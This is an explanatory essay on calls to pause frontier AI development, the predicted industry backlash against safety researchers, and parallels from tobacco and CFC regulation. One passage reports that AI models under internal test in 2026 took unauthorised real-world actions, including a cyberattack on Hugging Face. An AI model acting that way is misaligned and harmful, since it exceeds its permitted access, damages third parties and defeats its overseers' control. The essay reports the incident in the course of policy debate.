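# Calls to Pause AI, the Industry Backlash, and the Standing of Safety Researchers

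## The prediction of a backlash and the calls it concerns

A call to pause AI is a public demand that companies temporarily stop or slow development of the most capable AI systems. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have made such calls since March 2023, and in 2026 employees of AI companies made milder requests. Most of these people worry that AI will exceed human abilities before anyone knows how to control it. Some who share this worry think calling for a pause is a mistake because they expect a backlash, meaning organised or public opposition that arises in response to a demand and aims to defeat it or discredit those who made it. They fear that AI companies and the authorities would respond by playing down the danger, and that researchers who study it would lose money and influence.

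### Bostrom's prediction and his counterweight

The most compact statement of this fear is two sentences in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). The paper considers when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, and Bostrom leans towards building it quickly. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because it would bring medicine that reverses ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. When he lets safety research lower x over time, some delay is often worthwhile, usually a few years at most, and it is most worthwhile late, once the capability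 exists. So Bostrom does not oppose every pause. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom nonetheless reads the paper as a case for acceleration, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Nobody can set the date of superintelligence at will, as Bostrom grants, though these models treat it as a free choice. Attempts to change the date have side effects, and he lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the push for one, could do harm. Some require an actual pause. For example, hardware might keep improving while training is stopped, so that progress comes in a dangerous jump once training resumes. Others, including the thirteenth, require only the attempt. The push for a pause, he writes, "galvanizes supporters of AI to push back". Leading AI firms and "AI authorities" then "close ranks to downplay risk", and safety researchers lose resources and influence, as do policy experts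 who worry about AI risk.

Bostrom gives no probability, date or example for the backlash. He presents it as something that could happen, and says of the list as a whole only that the ways to backfire are "many and quite plausible", so "prediction" is a stronger word than his claim supports. The claim is still specific enough to test, because he specifies who would act and who would lose.

Right after the list, he says that a call that fails in its main aim might still do some good by raising funding for safety work, "as a more acceptable alternative to pausing", or by pushing the world to prepare more seriously for advanced AI. He does not explain how the funding would come about, but a government or company that refuses to stop could pay for research instead and point to it when critics complain. That would increase the money that reaches safety researchers, whereas the predicted backlash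 would reduce it. Both could happen if companies cut their safety teams while philanthropists gave more.

Another item on the list is easy to confuse with the backlash. In this scenario, calls for a pause go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility over time, even if no one opposes them. A researcher whom ministers consulted in 2023 and ignored in 2025 might have been affected by either process, and only evidence that someone pushed back would point to the backlash.

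### Four links, and what would test them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chipmakers, mainly Nvidia, sell the processors, and investors supply the capital and expect a return. Officials include legislators, regulators and the staff of government bodies that test AI models. Bostrom's "AI authorities" most naturally means these officials, though it could also include eminent scientists. Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, and many of them work for frontier developers. Safety advocates campaign for rules or limits on AI, and some are also researchers. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, funded much early safety work, which tied the field's reputation to the movement's.

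Bostrom's two sentences break into four links.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents mobilise | New groups, campaigns or political money whose organisers name a pause call as their reason | Opposition no larger than before the call, or opposition over some other quarrel |
| Firms and authorities play down risk | The same company or official describes the danger as smaller after the call than before, with no new findings to explain the change | Warnings that stay as strong or grow stronger |
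| Safety researchers lose funding | Falling grants, staff numbers or computing budgets for safety work | Steady or rising sums, above all from funders who reject a pause |
| Safety researchers lose influence | Lost posts, advisory seats or access to unreleased models; officials who stop asking for advice | New posts and access; rules that follow researchers' proposals |

The last two links together make up what Bostrom calls marginalising. Anyone can check for marginalisation if it is defined as a measurable loss of funding, position or access to decision-makers. Criticism alone does not count. A hostile speech or a week of online ridicule may be evidence that opponents have mobilised, but its targets can end up with larger budgets than before.

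Public statements are an awkward measure of the second link. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, claimed in posts quoted by NDTV that executives soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" and admit fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate what companies believe, and they may do so whether or not anybody has called for a pause. Testing the prediction therefore requires comparing a speaker's tone after a call with the same speaker's tone before it.

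Funding can mislead in a different way, because AI spending has grown so fast that safety budgets could rise every year and still shrink as a share of the total. A rising sum fits the counterweight, since researchers have more to work with. A falling share may mean that they have less influence inside a company, but it may equally mean that the company has spent heavily on chips. Bostrom's wording, "reducing their resourcing", suggests that he means the sum.

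The prediction also requires each link to cause the next, which may not happen, since opponents can mobilise and lose. If researchers lost their grants because a donor went bankrupt, the third link would have come true, but that would not confirm the backlash.

### What each call asked for

The word "pause" covers demands that differ in what should stop, for how long and on whose authority.

- 22 March 2023. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs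 about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research, and products already on the market, could carry on.
- 22 October 2025. The same institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would stay in force until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and also "strong public buy-in". This is a ban with conditions for lifting it and no end date. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon among the supporters as well.
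- 25 March 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, the event that Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported for the Associated Press. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version only on 24 June, with nine cosponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).
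- 28 July 2026. Employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development.
- 8 September 2026. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social network X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".
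- 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI, in a September 2026 report on how Sam Altman and Elon Musk received it, gives his three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

The data-centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is broader than its title suggests. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that meet a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains, prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and let affected communities refuse them. The bill would also ban exports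 of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. It would not limit the training of models on existing machines. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that the sponsors intend the bill to slow AI development, but a builder or a power company could oppose it without holding any view on superintelligence.

The three most recent items all stop short of demanding a full halt. The July statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the statement and pointed out that it concerns preparing for future coordination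 and does not call for a change in the present pace. Coxon came closer to calling for a pause, writing that preventing a global race "may require" sacrifices "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He presented this as a possible necessity rather than a demand, and Forlini (2026) complained that he never told his readers what they should do. Amodei asked for a slower, coordinated pace.

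Outside the companies, the AI Futures Project made a firmer proposal that summer. The nonprofit, known for a grim 2025 forecast of AI development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The prediction sets frontier developers against the people who want a pause, which fits 2023 fairly well. But by July 2026 some of the most senior people at those developers had signed a request for the means to slow down, so a developer that opposed the request would have been opposing its own leadership. The events of autumn 2026 are also too recent to test much of the prediction, because grants and appointments take months or years to change, even though companies and officials can react to an essay within a day. Of the calls, only the 2023 letter is old enough to test all four links.

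The six calls are also not independent tests of the prediction. The findings in the data-centre bill quote the 2023 letter at length and the 2025 statement nearly in full, and they cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to slow down if others did. Anyone who attacks the bill is therefore partly attacking the earlier calls.

### Other causes at work in the same years

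Even if every step in the prediction came true after March 2023, the calls might have had little to do with it, since several other events in those years could have produced the same result.

Some of the hostility to safety advocates predates the first letter calling for a pause. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. The collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation and removed a source of funding four months before that letter. Amodei, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), laments that many wealthy people, especially in technology, have come to regard philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless". That attitude could reduce grants for safety work even if no one had called for a pause.

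Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. Amodei puts the prize at "literally trillions of dollars per year" and calls it a trap because so much money makes restraint hard. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own offering. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to sound calm whatever campaigners do, but also reason to sound worried, since US law requires it to disclose risks to investors. Nolan notes that these might include existential risks.

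Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024 on a platform that promised to repeal his predecessor's executive order on AI. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) account of Amodei's essay, talk of AI doom peaked in 2023 and 2024 and then gave way to talk of opportunity. This shift came after the first letter, as the prediction implied, but it also coincided with the arrival of a government that wanted fewer rules. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whether the letter or the change of government explains it.

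If safety researchers gained money or attention in late 2026, frightening incidents could explain it as well as Bostrom's counterweight could. Models under internal test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world that year, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the new interest in slowing down to that summer's leaps in capability. Nolan traces the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the concern that produced the July statement, but both companies were also investigating the incidents when they paused.

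Campaigners can make the same mistake in their own favour. In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk and listed what had happened "since then": a stricter draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, and emergency meetings at the White House. But ChatGPT had been released only four months before the letter, and legislators might have held the hearings without the letter.

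Some evidence can be stronger than a sequence of dates. An opponent may say outright that a pause call moved him to act, although people do not always give their real reasons. Organisations that backed a call may fare worse than similar ones that stayed out of it. Timing can also sometimes rule out a cause. The 2024 election and the 2026 incidents cannot have caused hostility that appeared in the summer of 2023, though FTX might have contributed a good deal to it.

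## Arguments that calling for a pause provokes opposition, and replies

Bostrom describes a sequence of events in two sentences and gives almost no reasons for it. Other writers have supplied reasons since 2023, mostly in essays and online debates, and older work in economics and sociology is also relevant. These writers' combined argument has four premises. A pause would threaten a few companies' large profits. Those companies organise more easily than the public that a pause would protect. They fight calls for a pause by discrediting the people who make them. Officials and donors then avoid everyone they connect with those calls, including researchers who never asked for a pause.

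### Who would lose money

The size of the threat depends on what the caller wants stopped. The six-month halt that the 2023 letter asked for would have reduced OpenAI's lead by giving its rivals time to catch up with GPT-4. The data-centre bill of March 2026 goes much further. In *Press Play To Continue*, published a week after the bill appeared, Anton Leicht expects a ban on building data centres to crash the AI market. A crash would hurt chipmakers, construction firms and shareholders, most of whom have no part in training models.

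Most other people might hardly notice a pause in research. A commenter on *AI pause*, an online essay in favour of pausing soon, contrasts such a pause with the Covid lockdowns, which became unpopular because they disrupted daily life. If that is right, opposition to a research pause would have to come from companies and their allies, as Bostrom supposes. The argument is weaker for a measure that wipes out savings, because people would notice the loss.

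So the first premise is most likely to be true of chipmakers and investors, who would lose under almost any version of a pause. How much a frontier developer would lose depends on whether its rivals stop too. That may be why senior people at frontier developers could sign the July 2026 request for the means to slow down.

### Firms against a scattered public

The second premise comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he asked why large groups with a common interest so often fail to act on it. Members benefit whether or not they help, and one person's help rarely decides the outcome, so most leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to gain even after paying the whole cost alone. Protection from an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone alive, while a fairly small number of companies and investors would bear most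 of the cost of a pause. Olson's reasoning therefore suggests that the companies would find it easier to organise than the public would.

Public concern about AI looks scattered. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers worried about runaway AI, and finds little that unites them. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, likewise calls AI protests local and disconnected. One explanation, from *What happens after we stop AI*, is that the slogan "Stop AI" promises only that things will get worse more slowly, and few people rally to that.

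But Olson's theory allows exceptions, and two apply here. A rich member of a large group may pay for a campaign himself, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors who back the AI safety movement have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade. Some of that money now buys an audience. In 2025 and 2026, all the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew about 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The other exception is a data centre's neighbours, who bear a large local burden and so have the same reason to organise as a company does.

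Companies also lose political fights sometimes. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay from September 2025, Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition, which the populist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled. He adds in the later essay that a mixed coalition finds it easier to block a law than to write one. Calling for a pause gives such a coalition the harder task of writing a law.

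But that advantage is a problem for the argument as a whole. If companies can expect to defeat a pause in Congress anyway, they have little need to spend money or goodwill on attacking the people who ask for it, so support for the second premise weakens the third.

### When opponents organise, and whom they attack

A countermovement is a movement organised to oppose another. In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg expect one when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and the people under threat can find political allies. They also expect the conflict to last longer where authority is divided, because the losing side can try again elsewhere. The United States divides authority between its federal and state governments.

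On this theory, the first pause letter should have provoked little opposition, since no company stopped. The introduction to *Debate series*, which set up an online debate about pausing in September 2023, said the letter was unlikely to stop anything but had succeeded in drawing substantial attention to slowing AI. The theory's conditions are easier to meet in 2026, when members of Congress have written a bill and company leaders talk of a slower pace.

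The theory also implies that moderation gives little protection to researchers whose proposals are working, which is awkward for people who want them to keep quiet about a pause. Opponents respond to signs of success, so a modest bill on safety testing that is about to pass threatens them more than a sweeping ban that will never reach a vote.

Softer wording may not help either. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) observes that people who block new housing near their homes ask for affordable homes or protected habitats, which nobody likes to argue against, and never say that they oppose housing. Clare suggests that AI campaigners do the same by demanding that companies prove a powerful new model safe before releasing it. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody yet knows how to prove this, the demand amounts to a pause under another name. Companies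 would presumably see this too.

*Toward a Theory of Backlash* (2008), by the political scientists Jane Mansbridge and Shauna Shames, defines backlash as a reaction in which a group that has lost some of its power tries to regain it by coercion, which can range from ridicule and ostracism to violence. Lobbying against a proposal is not backlash in this sense, and the 2023 letter took no power from anyone. On their account, backlash is most likely after a movement has won something. The account does lend the third premise some support, because ridicule and ostracism target people and take very little effort.

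Leicht argues that the attack would spread to people who never joined the campaign, because few outsiders know AI safety well and the most visible group shapes how they see the whole field. Protest movements also need attention, and seeking it leads to overstatement and embarrassing allies, which opponents can use against everyone in the field. As a precedent, he cites the damage that the fall of FTX's founder did to AI safety, although his fall had less to do with AI than a street protest about it does.

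Leicht's most concrete evidence is his claim that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching safety donors' funding of policy work and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the main funders. He names no official and no case. If he is right, officials were reacting to the source of the money, and would have dismissed a researcher with the same donor even if nobody had called for a pause. PauseAI, a campaign group, took part in the fight over state laws without discrediting the winning side. Leicht attributes this to its role being so small compared with Bannon's.

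### Whether an extreme demand hurts moderates or helps them

The fourth premise is about what sociologists call the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. The effect is negative if outsiders think less of the whole movement because of its extremists. It is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or if supporting the moderates seems a good way to reduce pressure from the extremists.

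Herbert Haines examined both possibilities in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He traced the outside income of the main American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970, a period in which part of the movement turned to Black Power and riots broke out in many cities. The moderate organisations' income rose, while groups that had turned radical lost funding. Haines concluded that militancy had led white donors to support the moderates. His data can't fully separate the effect of militancy from that of other events in the 1960s, but the pattern fits Bostrom's suggestion that failed pause calls might raise safety funding.

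Radicals are likely to help moderates when outsiders can tell the two groups apart, when the moderates offer something a nervous donor or official can accept, and when the radicals cause enough trouble to make an alternative attractive. Moderates are likely to lose if the groups share funders, staff or a name, or if the authorities feel strong enough to refuse both. Experiments on how radical flanks affect public opinion test some of this directly.

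Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates who look clearly distinct from them. He doubts that this applies to AI safety, since the same donors may fund the protesters and the policy experts. He also argues that the data-centre bill has no moderate wing to benefit, because its support comes from the populist left and the populist right. Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, both moderate Democrats, rejected the whole idea within hours, using words such as "idiocy". Senator Elissa Slotkin had her own AI proposal, but to Leicht it does not even seem to address the same problems. Any moderate who borrowed from the bill would probably take the popular part about jobs and leave out the part about catastrophe.

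His own account of the politics partly undercuts this. He expects lawmakers to condemn the moratorium as an easy way to show that their own AI proposals are not hostile to growth. A senator who does that is using the radical demand to make a milder safety bill easier to pass, which is a positive flank effect even if it feels like an insult to the campaigners. Safety researchers gain only if the milder bill contains something they want. Premise four holds only if the senator also shuns those researchers, and a senator can condemn a ban on data centres without doing so.

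Leicht urges funders of AI safety to clearly distance themselves from attempts to build a popular movement. If they did, campaigners would lose money and researchers would probably keep theirs. Replying to a critic under the September 2025 essay, Leicht explained that he objects to "building and incubating" public involvement as a strategy, not to public involvement as such.

Supporters of a pause cite climate protest as a precedent. One commenter on Clare's essay recalls that Extinction Rebellion demanded net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025, and credits such demands with bringing the milder target of 2050 into the mainstream. He does not show that the protests had this effect. Leicht thinks the comparison fails because almost any cut in emissions is progress for climate activists, even if the policy is watered down, whereas a watered-down pause could leave the world in more danger than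 no pause.

### Judging the call by the pause it would bring

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) gives the fullest defence of that last belief. Despite its title, it is mostly about what would happen after a government had imposed a pause. Nora Belrose argues that researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, that chips would keep improving in the meantime (a danger Bostrom also lists), and that work would move underground or to countries with looser rules. None of these effects is a backlash against safety researchers, and someone who accepted all of them could still think that calling for a pause is harmless because no government will listen.

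Parts of Belrose's essay do bear on the call for a pause. She places the burden of proof on campaigners, because societies do not usually halt new technologies. She also insists that campaigners answer for the policy governments would actually adopt if the campaign succeeded, which may differ a good deal from the one campaigners want. She thinks a real pause would probably leave out important countries and chip development, and that the decision about when to lift it would become a culture war in which the state of safety research hardly mattered. This last forecast resembles Bostrom's worry about polarisation, except that she expects the polarisation after the pause begins.

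In a later essay, Leicht explains why the policy would change before it became law. The coalition against AI includes people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction. Those worried about extinction have the smallest constituency, so their demands are the first to be dropped when the details are settled. Politicians who want a victory before the next presidential primaries will pass the domestic ban and put off the international treaty, which Leicht considers the only thing that could make a pause safe.

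*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a point-by-point reply, disputes the claim that campaigners have enough power to do damage but not enough to get what they want. The reply predicts that concern about extinction will keep growing and that the national security establishment will resist a pause that binds only the United States. It argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, so people who care about catastrophe should join and steer it. In the comments, Leicht agreed that the movement is coming but said he thinks safety advocates will have too little influence to steer it. He said they can damage the standing of their own cause by tying it to a movement with other aims.

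Both sides are predicting how much influence a small group would have inside a large coalition. Leicht's position looks stronger on the treaty, which would take years to negotiate and most of the coalition does not need. His critic has the stronger argument on timing, because Leicht assumes that Congress will keep thinking about AI much as it did in early 2026.

### Warnings that nobody heeds

Bostrom also worries that unheeded warnings will discredit the people who gave them. How much credibility they should lose depends on what they predicted. If three years pass without disaster, someone who had put the chance of disaster in that period at 5 per cent should lose almost no credibility, because she thought this was by far the most likely outcome, while someone who had called disaster nearly certain should lose nearly all of it. Politicians and journalists seldom track predictions this carefully,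 and they may dismiss both warnings as false alarms.

A specific demand makes the problem worse, because critics can later judge it against what happened. The 2023 letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Leicht observes that a movement built around a pause at that level would be unworkable today. Even a defender of pausing who replied to Bostrom online granted that a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but maintained that one in 2026 would not be.

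Milder language can also damage a researcher's credibility. If a researcher believes that AI might kill everyone but asks only for better reporting rules, listeners may conclude that he does not mean it. One commenter on Clare's essay finds Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, more credible than Anthropic's chief executive for this reason. Officials and the public may well judge the same statement differently, so calling for a pause can raise a speaker's standing with one audience and lower it with the other.

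### The case for asking in public

Elmore supports an indefinite global pause on frontier models and argued for public campaigning in the same 2023 debate as Belrose. She distinguishes an inside game of working within companies and government from an outside game of putting pressure on them. The AI safety field had relied almost entirely on the inside game. In her view, the two help each other. Groups that test models for dangerous abilities depend on companies for access, and a company under public pressure has more reason to let them in. Her argument responds directly to the fear that researchers will lose access, since she predicts that public pressure will increase it.

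Elmore's main example is animal welfare. The Humane League both negotiates with food companies and protests against them, while the more radical Direct Action Everywhere breaks into farms and films the conditions. Companies sign voluntary commitments partly because the alternative is worse. Elmore reports that animal advocates seldom worry that radicals will harm their reputation, and that moderates may even gain access to companies more easily. The analogy is limited because a food company can adopt better cages and stay in business, while a frontier developer that agrees to a pause must stop making its next product.

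She also reverses Belrose's burden of proof, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. She thinks a loud demand for a pause moves the starting point of the discussion in that direction and makes strict licensing look like a compromise. Elmore concedes that such demands could harm the relationships of people who work inside the system, as many have told her they fear. She considers partisanship the greatest downside. If Donald Trump took up the phrase "Pause AI", she wrote, his opponents might turn against regulation overnight. But she expects AI to become a partisan issue whatever campaigners do.

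Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the related argument that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Others hope that the hostility will fall on AI companies. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) argues that people who lose jobs to AI or come to fear it will treat it as evil and stigmatise the companies and their funders. That stigma might also fall on safety researchers, many of whom work for those companies.

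Researchers could also lose out without any hostile opponent. A company under public pressure may favor safety work that looks good to outsiders over the most useful technical research, which is hard to explain. Compliance and publicity staff could gradually take over the budget, even if total spending on "safety" rose. This is a stronger objection to Elmore's proposal than the fear of offending companies, because the harm would result from the campaign's success.

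Bostrom's critics also reply that pause campaigners can't be held responsible, because companies and officials were already playing down risk and pushing researchers aside. This is a weaker answer to a 2026 paper than it seems, since the first pause letter was almost three years old by then and might have contributed to this behavior. But the reply does correct the way people usually state the worry, because only the harm a call adds to what would have happened without it should count against the call.

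### A break-even example

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that correction. Suppose a call costs safety researchers an amount of influence L with probability p, and gains them an amount G with probability q. Both can happen. The expected change in their influence is qG − pL, so the call pays if

qG > pL, or equivalently p < qG/L.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, researchers start with 100 units of influence, L is 30 and G is 20. Someone who looks only at what might happen after the call could put p at 40 per cent and q at 50 per cent. The expected gain is then 10 and the expected loss is 12. The call fails the test because p is above its break-even value of 10/30, or about 33 per cent.

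Now suppose that 15 of the 40 percentage points are losses that would have happened anyway, for instance because of a change of government. The call then accounts for only 25 points, and it passes. The gains need the same correction. If 20 of the 50 points would have come anyway from the release of an impressive new model, q falls to 30 per cent and the call fails again.

| Invented case | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net change |
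|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the call counts as its effect | 0.50 × 20 = 10 | 0.40 × 30 = 12 | −2 |
| Losses that would have come anyway removed | 0.50 × 20 = 10 | 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 | +2.5 |
| Gains that would have come anyway removed as well | 0.30 × 20 = 6 | 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 | −1.5 |

Campaigners want an actual pause, and influence is only a means. If the call has a 1 per cent chance of bringing about a pause, and somebody who shares Elmore's view values a pause at 500 units of influence, the last row rises by 5, from −1.5 to +3.5. Somebody who agrees with Belrose that a pause would do great harm might value it at −500, which lowers the row to −6.5 instead. These two people could agree on every probability in the table, and on how companies and officials would react, and still disagree about whether to sign the letter.

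## Company records from tobacco, chemicals and fossil fuels

Companies in other industries have faced demands to restrict a profitable product or stop selling it, and lawsuits later forced some of them to hand over their files. Historians can compare what managers at those companies knew with what they told the public, which nobody can yet do for an AI company. Much of what historians have found is manufactured doubt, a company's effort to make evidence of harm look more uncertain than it is.

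### Cigarette companies pay for research

In December 1953, after the press reported research linking smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York to agree on a response. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility", said they believed cigarettes were not injurious, and promised to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, helped set it up. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, because they could use research to amplify the sceptics and keep a controversy going.

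Sugar producers had created their own research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. He may have brought some of the method with him.

The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave scientists roughly $300 million over four decades. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's chapter for the European Environment Agency, describes how lawyers and executives chose which projects the industry funded. Most proposals had no independent peer review. Law firms paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of the effects of stress and low-protein diets. Bero cites reviews that found industry-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor, though their methods are not consistently worse than other studies'. The bias can come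 from which questions are asked and which results are published. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) report in *The Science for Profit Model* that when experiments on rats at Philip Morris produced unwelcome results about nicotine addiction, the company told the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never publish.

Tobacco executives also made public statements that contradicted their companies' records. Cigarette companies knew in the 1960s that nicotine was addictive, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, but the chief executive of Brown and Williamson told Congress in 1994 that it was not. Bero quotes a 1986 memo in which that company's lawyer advised its affiliate British American Tobacco to stop producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places where the information might help people who sued.

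Second-hand smoke was harder for the companies to defend because the people it harmed had not chosen to smoke. The companies tried to change the standard of proof. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, and for second-hand smoke it is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. Legg and colleagues describe industry campaigns, called "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology", to make officials disregard any relative risk below 2. The threshold has some logic, because if the relative risk is R, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure is (R − 1)/R, which reaches one half when R is 2. At 1.2 the share is one in six, which still means many deaths when millions of people live or work with smokers, but the proposed standard would have prevented regulators from acting. In the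 1990s the companies lobbied to write the threshold into European rules and failed.

Some of the tobacco companies' criticism had merit. The US Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992. Bero reports that the agency had improved its assessment in response to valid objections, and that the volume of industry comments probably delayed its release. The companies later defeated the assessment in court on procedural grounds.

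Tobacco companies also promoted voluntary codes on labelling and marketing, which they knew did not work, to head off binding rules and keep their access to governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large company based in Britain.

The research programme ended after 1998, when the companies settled with 46 US states. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to dissolve the Council and two related bodies. In 2006 a federal judge barred the companies from re-creating these bodies in any form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

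Tobacco companies played down the risk while paying for more research, which complicates the prediction about AI. For 44 years they operated under the arrangement in Bostrom's counterweight, in which companies fund research instead of facing restrictions. Larger safety budgets at AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that researchers had gained influence, unless one also knew who chose the projects and who could publish bad news.

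### DuPont changes sides on CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. Within months the two chemists urged a ban on releasing CFCs into the air, which makes this case the closest of the three to a pause call.

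DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, answered that the theory was unproven. In 1975 its chairman promised in newspaper advertisements that the company would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. US regulators banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, although DuPont was still not convinced. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to cap the remaining uses, producers and their customers formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose it. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November, new rules became less likely, and DuPont wound down its research on substitutes.

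British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1986 the Alliance and then DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted going further, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the scientific evidence did not show a need for drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel convened by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

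The speed of that last step suggests that DuPont was responding to evidence. Commercial reasons better explain the change of 1986, because scientists did not confirm until 1987 that CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. Its chemists knew of possible substitutes, but no customer would pay extra for them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. A limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont had the laboratories to enter it early. In 1986 it estimated that it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation made them worth buying.

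Competition was one reason DuPont preferred a treaty to a national limit. American producers had already lost most of their spray-can business, while European rivals such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France still had theirs and resisted deep cuts. Once a national limit looked likely, DuPont was better off with a treaty, which would bind the Europeans too, than with a law from Congress that might restrict only American companies.

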